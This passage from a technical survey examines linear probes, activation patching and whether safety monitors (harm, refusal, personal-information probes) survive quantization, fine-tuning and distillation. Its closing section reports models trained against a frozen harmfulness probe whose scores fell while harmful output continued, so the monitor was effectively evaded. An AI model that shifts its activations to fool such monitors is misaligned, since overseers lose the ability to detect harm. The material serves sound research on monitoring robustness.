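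The evidence shows that pushing along these probe directions rarely has an effect, which is a narrower claim than Xun's conclusion that models encode a variable long before they use it. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.909, so some part of the model carried that information to the output. The size of the push is also hard to compare across checkpoints, because the typical component of an activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training in the largest model. A push of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical component at the first checkpoint and less than half of it at the last. Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the push was too weak.

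Conversely, steering can work even when a readout rarely finds the answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering a Llama model at layer 4 made it name countries' capitals with 88% accuracy. But applying the model's own final readout to its intermediate activations put the right answer among the top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time. This pattern appeared in 10 of 72 cases. A trained probe might have done better, so the information wasn't necessarily absent.

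### Swapping the encoded value

Activation patching makes a more specific prediction. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the source run into the same place in the target run, and lets the target run continue:

h_target ← h_source

If the model uses what this activation encodes, the output should move toward the source's output.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* copied tokens between two runs of a 12-layer image model that counts squares and rectangles. The model represents each patch of an image with a token and reads its answer from an extra summary token. One run used an image with two objects, and the other used a copy with one of them deleted. In the middle layers, copying the remaining object's tokens from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. That object was the same in both images, so its tokens must have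 contained something about the rest of the image.

With a three-object source and a one-object target, patching the shared object raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the information it carried seems to have been imprecise. Checking only whether the answer changed would not have revealed this.

Patching a whole activation replaces everything it encodes, including much that has nothing to do with the property. To test one direction, Emneby and colleagues swapped only the component along v in their birth-year experiment:

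h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

The size of the change comes from real inputs, so there is no λ to choose.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, finds v by starting from a random direction, performing the swap, measuring how far the output is from the value the source should produce, and adjusting v to reduce that error. DAS therefore fits v to change the output rather than to predict the property, as a probe does. On Llama-2-7B, the DAS direction was 26 degrees from the ridge probe's and 85 degrees from the unpenalized probe's. Emneby and colleagues also restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions that the unpenalized probe weighted most, and it found nothing there that affected the output.

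The mean squared error after swaps along the DAS direction was 6.4, compared with 7.1 for the ridge probe and 13.7 with no intervention. An error of 6.4 still means missing the source's decade by about two and a half decades. If birth decades were spread evenly, an intervention that made the model predict the middle of the century for everyone would give an error of 8.25, so erasing the birth year could account for most of the improvement. Emneby and colleagues rule this out with a plot showing that the change in each prediction rises with the change needed to match the source.

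Wrong-value targets are a general way to make this check. The researcher swaps in several wrong values and tests whether the output follows each one. If swapping in a value from someone born in the 1940s has the same effect as swapping in one from someone born in the 1980s, the intervention has disrupted the model without setting the birth year.

### A direction that reads dates and a subspace that breaks the answers

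Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, tried to measure the difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days separate March 15 and June 22. At layer 1, a probe explained 98% of the variance in the dates' positions in the year. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace optimized for its effect on the answers lowered accuracy from 42% to zero.

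They compare the two subspaces by their principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces. The average over these is their "readout–mediator angle". For two random subspaces with k dimensions each, in a space of d dimensions, it is close to

arccos √(k/d)

With k = 2 and d = 2,304, the expected angle for a random subspace is 88.3 degrees. The measured angle was 88 degrees, so the probe's subspace was no closer to the optimized one than a random subspace would be. The same pattern appeared in four models from two families.

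The ablation result is good evidence that the answers don't need this encoding of the date. The probe places dates on a circle by predicting a sine and a cosine, which takes two dimensions. Information about which month the question named can survive in many other dimensions, and the model may use it. The angle adds little evidence, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proof that a large angle implies a small ablation effect assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. But in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that one principal direction had about 6,700 times the variance of their ridge probe's direction. Even a small overlap with a high-variance direction can matter.

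It's less clear that the four-dimensional subspace encodes dates. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but they trained it by deleting the subspace rather than swapping values. (They describe the training as minimizing the model's error during deletion, which would select harmless directions, so presumably they maximized it.) Such a search finds whatever the model needs to answer correctly. Deleting the subspace raised the loss on the correct answer by 69, which multiplies its probability by e^−69. If the deletion had removed only the dates and left the model's probability spread evenly over 365 durations, the correct one would still have a probability of about e^−5.9. The features most aligned with the subspace at that layer responded to forms of the verb "to be", so the deletion may have destroyed the model's ability to interpret the question. The damage was fairly specific, since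 accuracy on 240 unrelated prompts fell by only about 3 points. Much stronger evidence would be a swap that changed the answer from 99 days to another number predicted in advance.

Fadnavis and colleagues also followed Pythia-1.4B through training. A date probe explained 95.6% of the variance at step 0, before the model had learned anything, but removing the optimized subspace had an effect only later.

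### Patching between checkpoints

The methods so far compare inputs or directions within one checkpoint. Cross-checkpoint patching keeps the prompt x the same and changes the weights. Let h_A(x) be the activations that checkpoint A computes at some layer, for all the prompt's tokens, and let F_B be the layers of checkpoint B that come after it. Inserting A's activations into B gives the output

F_B(h_A(x))

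This is what a hybrid model would produce with A's early layers and B's late ones. The opposite hybrid gives F_A(h_B(x)).

Suppose checkpoint A refuses a harmful request and checkpoint B complies. We can build two hybrids by passing each checkpoint's early-layer activations to the other's late layers. The early layers' computation has changed if each hybrid behaves like the checkpoint that supplied its early layers, and the late layers' computation has changed if each behaves like the one that supplied its late layers. Repeating the test at every layer helps locate the change. The results may also be mixed. For example, both hybrids may comply because refusal needs both A's early and late layers. We later use such results to study how post-training changes the way models read out stored information.

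Putting activations from one checkpoint into the other only works if both checkpoints represent information in roughly the same coordinates. If training rotated the residual stream and the late layers adapted to the rotation, both hybrids could fail even though neither checkpoint had lost anything. Researchers can check for this by testing the hybrids on prompts where A and B agree, because the hybrids should agree there too. If they don't, the activations need to be realigned before they go into the other checkpoint.

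### Missing a dependence that exists

Redundant copies are a common reason for a false negative. If a model stores a property in two places and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in Emu3, another model trained on images and text. Removing its image-related direction in either the first eight layers or the last eight affected spatial tasks, and the pattern of damage across tasks was nearly the same (correlation 0.97). Their main test for this model removed the direction in both places. In general, researchers should remove suspected copies separately and then together, because a combined effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates redundancy.

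Later layers can also restore what an intervention removed. In the counting model, probes could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token flipped the answer only in the final layers. The experimenters suggest that attention was still writing the count from other tokens into the summary token, which would overwrite the patched value. After an ablation, a probe on later activations can show whether the property has returned. If it has, the researcher can repeat the ablation at every subsequent layer.

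Stale directions cause false negatives between related models as well as across checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues report that removing a direction from Chameleon lowered its navigation performance by 27.2 points, while removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, lowered it by only 2.0. They take this as evidence that multimodal training introduced the dependence. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so its coordinates have no particular relation to LLaMA's, and Chameleon's direction may be arbitrary in LLaMA. Estimating a spatial direction within LLaMA would be a fairer test. Their comparison of Qwen models, in which the text-only versions already showed part of the effect, is more informative.

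Comparing v with random directions can't reveal any of these errors, because random directions also have no effect. A positive control, swapping the whole activation at the same site, is more useful. If this changes the output but swapping along v doesn't, the site matters and v is either wrong or incomplete. If swapping the whole activation does nothing, no direction at that site could have passed the test.

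### Finding a dependence that doesn't exist

A large enough change to an activation will change almost any output. To measure how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, researchers can repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length, or of the same rank when they remove several directions. The random intervention should also change the activation by as much as the real one does, as in Zhang and colleagues' stricter control. Researchers also need to measure the damage to answers that the intervention should leave correct. For example, swapping the birth year between two people born in the same decade shouldn't change the predicted decade, and steering refusal shouldn't affect arithmetic.

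Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described a less obvious false positive in 2023. Suppose every activation has the form (s, 0), where s encodes the property. The later layers use only the second entry, which is always 0, so the output is always 0 and the model doesn't use s.

Swapping the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with s = +1 into one with s = −1 replaces −1/√2 with 1/√2, which adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the activation. The activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The opposite swap lowers the output from 0 to −1. The output now follows the property, but only because v combines a direction that encodes the property, which the model ignores, with a dormant direction that can affect the output. DAS may find such a v because it selects directions by whether swapping along them produces the right output.

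Random directions and wrong-value targets don't reliably expose this error, since v has a larger effect than the random directions and the output follows the target value. Swapping the whole activation exposes it, because the result is (1, 0) and the output stays at 0, whereas the partial swap changes the output. One can also check whether the edited activations resemble ordinary ones. Here the second entry becomes 1 or −1, values it never has on real inputs. In a real model, one can compare each component of the edited activations with its range on unedited text.

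### Testing at every checkpoint

A comparison across checkpoints should begin by fixing the output, the layer, the token position and a set of prompts. The next step is to fit a new probe at each checkpoint and score it on held-out examples, alongside the frozen probe. If the frozen probe fails and the new one succeeds, realignment can show whether a simple change of coordinates explains the difference. One runs both checkpoints on the same ordinary text and finds the rotation Q and shift t that minimize the total of

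‖h_old − (Q h_new + t)‖²

and then applies the frozen probe to Qh_new + t. The text for this fit shouldn't include the probe's test examples.

Next, the researcher estimates the current direction at each checkpoint, preferably by more than one method, such as the difference between class averages, a ridge probe and DAS. Estimating it separately on two halves of the data shows how much the estimate varies by chance. If two halves of the same checkpoint's data give directions 30 degrees apart, a 30-degree difference between checkpoints is not evidence that the direction changed.

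The researcher then intervenes at every checkpoint, including the first, with matched strength. One sensible way to match it is to move each activation by that checkpoint's difference between the class averages, which turns a typical harmless activation into a typical harmful one. Another is to move each activation by the same fraction of its length at every checkpoint. If training halves the separation between the classes but doesn't change the readout, the effect of the first intervention halves and the effect of the second stays the same. Using both therefore helps distinguish a weaker encoding from a less sensitive readout.

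Finally, effects at different checkpoints need a common scale, because further training can make all of a model's scores larger or smaller. One can divide the effect of swapping along v by the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same checkpoint, provided the whole swap has a clear effect. Each checkpoint also needs its own random directions for comparison. An effect that exceeds the random ones at one checkpoint but not at a later one doesn't establish a decline, because two almost equal effects can fall on either side of the cutoff. Showing a decline requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two effects.

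The table compares a later checkpoint with an earlier one, using the current direction at each:

| Retrained probe | Effect of swapping along the direction | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The output still depends on the property at this site | Whether other outputs do |
| Same | Smaller | The output depends less on this direction | Whether a second copy or later layers have taken over, or v is a worse estimate |
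| Worse | Smaller | Less of the property reaches the output from this site | Whether the readout has changed as well |
| Worse | Same | The output still depends on v | Whether the probe misses a non-linear encoding, or the remaining linear one is enough |

A poor score for the frozen probe is compatible with every row. Suppose the retrained harm probe is as accurate in October as in September, but swapping along the current harm direction no longer affects refusals. If swapping the whole activation still changes them, refusals depend on something else at that site, perhaps a separate refusal direction or a second encoding of harm. To tell these apart, the researcher can erase harm with LEACE, repeat the whole-activation swap, and check whether refusals still follow the source.

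## Safety probes kept after quantization, fine-tuning and distillation

Most updates to a deployed model are much smaller than the training run that produced it. A developer may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to reduce running costs, or fine-tune it on examples of a new task. The developer may also distill a stronger model into it by training it on text the stronger model generated. Several studies from 2026 kept a safety probe fixed across updates like these. They mostly find that the model still encodes the safety-related information, but they differ on whether the old probe can still detect it, and few of them test whether the model uses it.

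### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan tested four monitors on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the second detects personal information, and the third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic text. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Its prompts come from XSTest.

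Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. The other seven used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Each model had three adapters, one for following instructions, one for refusing harmful requests, and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more updates merged these adapters into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

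Duan fitted five probes for every monitor and layer, each on a different 85% of the training examples. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed only 2,520 of these because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantization methods.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 (%) | Ended below 0.70 (%) |
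|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the 0.05 cutoff. At cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantized cells lost at least that much, compared with more than 35% in every fine-tuning family. The fine-tuning percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,680 independent cells, because the cells come from only eight trained adapters, four per model. Merging an adapter changed almost nothing, so the merged versions add little independent evidence. It's also unclear whether QLoRA is worse than LoRA, because the QLoRA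 row contains only safety training while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training.

Failure rates varied as much between monitors as between updates. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information cells lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. These figures include the quantized cells, which almost never failed. The personal-information figure for fine-tuned cells alone must be between 82% and 86%. Duan suggests that the personal-information probe may rely on directions that vary little and are easily displaced. One of the adapters also directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

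The same 0.05 drop in AUROC can reflect different losses of separation between classes, depending on where a monitor started. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where D is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. The personal-information probe started at a median AUROC of 0.848, so it loses 0.05 when D shrinks by 19%. The refusal-compliance probe started at 0.993, so D has to shrink by 35% for the same loss. These starting points explain only part of the difference between the probes' median drops of 0.089 and 0.005, which correspond to D shrinking by about 31% and 8%.

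Small drops in AUROC can also hide losses that matter in deployment, where false alarms must be rare. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. The second number is noisy because, with about 150 harmless test prompts, a 1% rate allows only one false alarm.

Duan also tried to predict which monitors would fail, using information available before the update, such as the probe's original accuracy and the separation between the classes. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, predicted and actual drops had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the predictor's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the table's. A developer could use these predictions to decide which monitors to check first, but not to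 avoid checking them.

### Repairing a probe without labels

To find out whether the information had survived, Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The measure was the fraction of the lost AUROC that retraining recovered:

(retrained − frozen) / (original − frozen)

The median fraction of the drop recovered was 0.981. At that level, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948.

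Retraining needs labeled prompts, so Duan also tested realignment, which needs only unlabeled ones. Here a matrix A, fitted on pairs of activations from the same prompts, maps each updated activation h′ back to the original coordinates, and the old probe scores the result:

w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the updated activations, with weights Aᵀw, so the map can't add information that the updated model lacks. Fitting A by least squares makes the repaired score the best linear prediction of the old probe's score on the original model. The old probe's scores replace labels, so the repaired probe tends to reproduce the old probe's mistakes. The developer has to keep a copy of the original model to compute the pairs.

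Duan applied this repair to a grid of 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe hadn't lost enough to need it, and the repair succeeded in all of the other 111. The criterion for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. As written, it would count a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and stayed there. The scores after repair are better evidence. Personal-information probes scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and harmfulness probes scored 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

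Two controls test whether the result depends on the right map. The first replaces A with a random rotation, which would also work if any change of coordinates were enough. The second fits A after pairing each activation from the updated model with the original model's activation on a different prompt. This keeps the same activations and the same flexibility in the map, so it would work if matching the overall averages and spreads were enough. Both controls made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on the correspondence between the two models' activations on the same prompt.

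*Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that probes declined faster, and that the same remedy worked, in models of at most 160 million parameters. In all three runs, the probe fell close to chance within 1,500 steps of further training after it was fitted. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs restored it. The decline may have been faster than in Duan's models because ordinary training can change all the weights, while a LoRA adapter can make only a small correction. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe also declined during reinforcement learning on code, though less sharply.

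The same kind of map also worked between models trained from different random seeds, where the original probes had recovered no information. Those models never shared coordinates, so there was no earlier representation for training to move. A successful realignment therefore shows that the same information is linearly available in both models, but not that the second model kept the first one's representation or that its later layers read the information in the same way.

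### A stable refusal probe

One of Duan's adapters retrained the model's refusal behavior, yet the refusal-compliance probe was the most stable of the four, and its AUROC never fell below 0.70. Duan concludes that retraining a behavior does not necessarily make its monitor stale.

But XSTest labels each prompt as safe or unsafe regardless of how the model responds, so this monitor doesn't measure whether the model refuses. A model that never refused could still separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The result does show that safety training left this separation largely in place, where the old probe could find it. Duan ran no interventions and describes the study as behavioral rather than mechanistic, so we can't tell from it whether refusals depended on the separation before or after the update.

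In a study by Kadadekar that Varshney cites, 4-bit quantization lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while general output quality held up, and probes detected the damage poorly. A developer who saw only Duan's quantization results might conclude that the safety behavior was intact too.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did run interventions on a similar question, using sparse autoencoders trained on base models (the versions before chat training). Some of the base model's features came to activate on harmful instructions in the chat model, and intervening on these features confirmed that they mediate refusal. The chat model therefore uses features that already existed in the base model, but they respond to different inputs. A probe's score alone would not have shown that refusals depend on these features.

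*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports the opposite outcome. Its main method trains a model to keep chosen content readable by linear probes, and new probes then recovered that content with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. But patching the activations that held the content changed behavior by only about 0.003, so the training had made the content easy to decode without making the model depend on it.

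### From base models to distilled models

Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that distillation did not break more probes than Duan's adapters did, even though it is a heavier update. Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples produced with its larger R1 model, and the other was the original developer's chat model.

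The probes used the average activation over the last eight tokens to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones. XSTest pairs requests that use the same alarming words, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, and kept matching safe and unsafe types in the same split. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes' scores.

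To measure rotation, Tsatsos subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe prompts in each of two models, then took the angle between the two directions. This angle depends on the scale of each coordinate, and a few coordinates in a language model take very large values. Without rescaling, the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Tsatsos therefore first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model.

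| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: change in AUROC | Chat: angle | Chat: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The only three losses occurred at the three largest angles, but none exceeded 0.011. The old probe scored slightly higher on half of the distilled models than on the base model. With only 450 prompts, these changes are uncertain by a few hundredths, so somewhat larger losses are still possible.

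This conflicts with Duan less than it seems to, because both studies used XSTest, and the XSTest monitor survived best in Duan's benchmark too. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan's percentages cover six fixed layers, including poor ones. Neither result suggests that a personal-information probe would survive distillation.

Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes did worse there, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, but moving to a successor changed them by only −0.015 to +0.053. The threshold transferred less well. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Since the probes still ranked requests about as well as before, their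 scores had probably shifted upward, as in the translation example.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) shows with artificial data that how well moving the threshold repairs a probe depends on why its accuracy fell. A shift in the scores lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing AUROC, and moving the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, moving the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Duan's two criteria for failure both use AUROC, so the quantization results don't rule out a shift in the scores. Some quantization methods add offsets to the weights, which could cause such a shift.

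### How a probe can survive a rotation

In the two-dimensional example, a frozen probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes, so a 30-degree rotation leaves 87% of it. The probes on distilled models lost less than this predicts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on the distilled model scored 0.881, so a pure rotation of 34.9 degrees should have left the frozen probe at about 0.83, but it scored 0.875.

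One reason is that the direction between the class averages can turn without bringing the classes closer together along the probe's direction. Suppose distillation changes a from (2, 0) to (2, 1.2), which turns it by 31 degrees. The old probe uses only the first entry, where the classes are as far apart as before, so its accuracy stays at 0.977. A retrained probe can use both entries and reaches 0.990. If a had turned by the same angle without getting longer, the old probe's accuracy would have dropped to 0.957. Tsatsos's models show some sign of this, because in all eight cases a probe trained on the successor scored higher than the base probe had on the base model.

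The new component may also lie where the noise is large. If the noise in the second entry has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the retrained probe's separation is only

√(2² + (1.2/3)²) = 2.04

The old probe's separation is 2, so it keeps 98% of the available separation despite the same angle of 31 degrees. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. The uncertainty for each model is large, and the chat models showed no consistent difference, so the evidence is at best suggestive.

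The angle between two probes' weights can be even more misleading. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 79 degrees apart. But if the first entry of the activations has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.01, the second entry adds almost nothing to either probe's score, so the two probes rank inputs almost identically.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that takes the variation into account:

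uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores on the data. For the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5), the correlation is 0.999, while the ordinary cosine is 0.20.

Ying and colleagues fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on another within the same model. On truthfulness datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 44%. On general language tasks, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) attributes the ordinary cosine's weaker results to noise from the thousands of directions in which activations barely vary. Its data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions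 in a space of 8,192.

The same formula could compare an old probe with a retrained one, with Σ computed from the new checkpoint's activations. A high value would mean that the two probes give similar scores, but ablating their directions could still have different effects, because later layers may respond strongly to a direction along which activations barely vary.

### How much of an angle is noise

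Two halves of one checkpoint's data give slightly different directions. Varshney derives the expected cosine between them, called the noise floor, for directions computed as the difference between class averages.

Suppose we have n prompts per class and split them into halves. Let δ be the true distance between the class averages, d the number of dimensions, and σ the standard deviation within a class in each dimension. Each half gives an estimate equal to the true difference plus noise, and the noise has variance 4σ²/n in every dimension. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the dot product of the two estimates averages δ². The squared length of each estimate averages δ² + 4dσ²/n, because noise makes it longer. The expected cosine is therefore about

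1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ²/(dσ²)

The floor rises with more prompts or a larger separation and falls with more dimensions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, Varshney measured floors between 0.979 and 0.994 across layers, so two halves of the same data gave directions 6 to 12 degrees apart even though the model hadn't changed.

Varshney then compared the refusal direction before and after quantization, using 89 prompts per class. The cosine between the two directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Directions computed from two halves of the data within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 ± 0.005, so 4-bit quantization rotated the direction by more than noise explains. The comparison is cautious because both models received the same prompts, and shared noise should make their directions agree more closely than those from separate halves. The rotation would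 reduce a frozen probe's separation by only a few percent, which fits the small losses Duan found after 4-bit quantization.

Fitted probe weights are less stable than differences between class averages. Tsatsos found that the weights of probes fitted to the base and distilled models were 40 to 48 degrees apart, while the differences between class averages were only 31 to 35 degrees apart. Tsatsos didn't measure the angle between two probes fitted to the same model, and so treats the cosines between weights as lower bounds on agreement. That angle could be large, since the least similar fits to Llama 3.1 8B in the previous section were typically about 35 degrees apart.

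Refitting can change a probe's behavior as well as its angle. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gave one unchanged model 15 versions of a prompt and fitted a new truth probe for each. These probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on a kind of trial they hadn't been fitted on. For one version, the new probe and a frozen one both scored 1.000 on the kind of trial used for fitting, but on the other kind the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Someone who saw only the refitted probes might have concluded that the prompt had inverted the model's representation of truth.

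These results help in judging the rotation Nabi reported after reinforcement learning, where the average cosine was about 0.45 for both probe weights and differences between class averages. Nabi didn't measure a noise floor, but Varshney's reasoning gives a rough one for the differences between averages. With 200 examples per class in each of two fresh samples, the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 2/κ). For noise alone to lower it to 0.453, the classes would have to be only about 0.09 standard deviations apart per dimension. Varshney measured 0.84 to 1.57 in a different model with different prompts. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the change in the differences between averages, but this is less clear for the probe weights, which vary more between fits.

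The rotation may also not be specific to reasoning. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction. Nabi had no such controls, but final-layer activations for the same prompt before and after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, which suggests that the representation changed broadly.

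Reinforcement learning may not have caused all of that change. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined models trained from the same four base models by reinforcement learning alone, and their safety directions had cosines of at least 0.999 with the originals. Nabi used a public checkpoint trained by someone else, so the two models may differ in other ways, such as the weights from which that training started. Nabi also didn't apply the old probe to the new activations, which would have shown how much of its accuracy remained after the rotation.

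## Fine-tuning a model against its own harmfulness probe

Unlike the updates in the previous section, training a model to get low scores from a harm probe targets the probe itself. The model can lower the scores by writing less harmful text or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer responds to the harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* measures harmful output separately from the probe's score, which distinguishes these two outcomes.

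### The training loop

The experimenters started with two models that comply with most harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct, from which they had removed the directions that produce refusals, a procedure called abliteration. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer never trained to refuse. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the public BeaverTails dataset.

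At each of up to 50 training steps, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The probe gives every token of these answers a score z, which is positive for harm, and training adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

A token that scores 2.5 contributes 3.5 to this loss, and a token that scores −1 or lower contributes nothing. A second term penalizes changes to the model's word predictions on ordinary instructions. Neither term rewards refusals or any other particular kind of answer.

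The experimenters compared a frozen probe with two kinds of refitted probe. A continuously updated probe resumes fitting from its current weights after each step, while a retrained one starts from scratch. Both refits use the same 1,500 BeaverTails answers, passed through the current model. The experimenters also tried a non-linear detector with 16 probes, which flags a token if any of them does.

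The table gives each model's StrongREJECT score on 40 harmful requests. Another language model assigns this score, from 0 to 1, based on how much usable harmful content the answers contain. Each row describes the checkpoint with the least harmful output on a separate set of prompts, among checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on general benchmarks. The AUROC columns are for a new linear probe fitted after training, at its best layer.

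| Detector and regime | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
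| 16 probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Updating the probe clearly matters, but we can't tell from the table which way of updating it is better, because the Llama checkpoint with the continuously updated linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in a second on the same prompts.

### A falling score while harmful output continued

With frozen probes, the training loss went to zero, so almost every token scored −1 or lower, but harmfulness on the prompts used during training runs stayed above 0.40. The frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless answers until the harmful average crossed the threshold. A plot of the first five steps for Llama shows the two groups moving together toward the harmless side while staying separable. A developer who watched only this probe would have seen it stop flagging answers and might have concluded that the harmful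 behavior had stopped too.

Training can easily lower this loss without changing the model's text. The first term rewards low probe scores, and a shift shared by all activations can lower every score. The second term doesn't prevent such a shift, because it constrains the model's predictions and later layers can cancel a constant. When the experimenters refit the probe, its threshold moves with the activations, so the shift no longer reduces the loss. This probably explains much of why updating the probe changed what the model wrote.

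A shared shift can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave AUROC unchanged. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on the same two models and tested the original probe on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used for training was fixed or refitted. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. When they continued the training on Mistral for 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning that it scored the harmful answer lower in about 70% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer.

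The activations may shift together at first and change in other ways later. The loss also favors unequal movement, because it pushes down only tokens that score above −1, so harmful answers have further to move than harmless ones. Either way, moving the threshold would not have repaired the original probe in Fel and colleagues' runs.

### An accurate probe after harmful output fell

The new probe's AUROC is 0.90 for all three Llama models trained against a linear probe, although their harmfulness scores are 0.53, 0.22 and 0.10. This AUROC therefore does not indicate which models still complied with harmful requests.

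One reason is that the new probe is tested on BeaverTails answers, which the trained model didn't write. Its AUROC measures how well the model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless text, and they can do this even if the model never writes harmful text. The probe also responds to individual words. One trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores in that recipe to the word "bomb".

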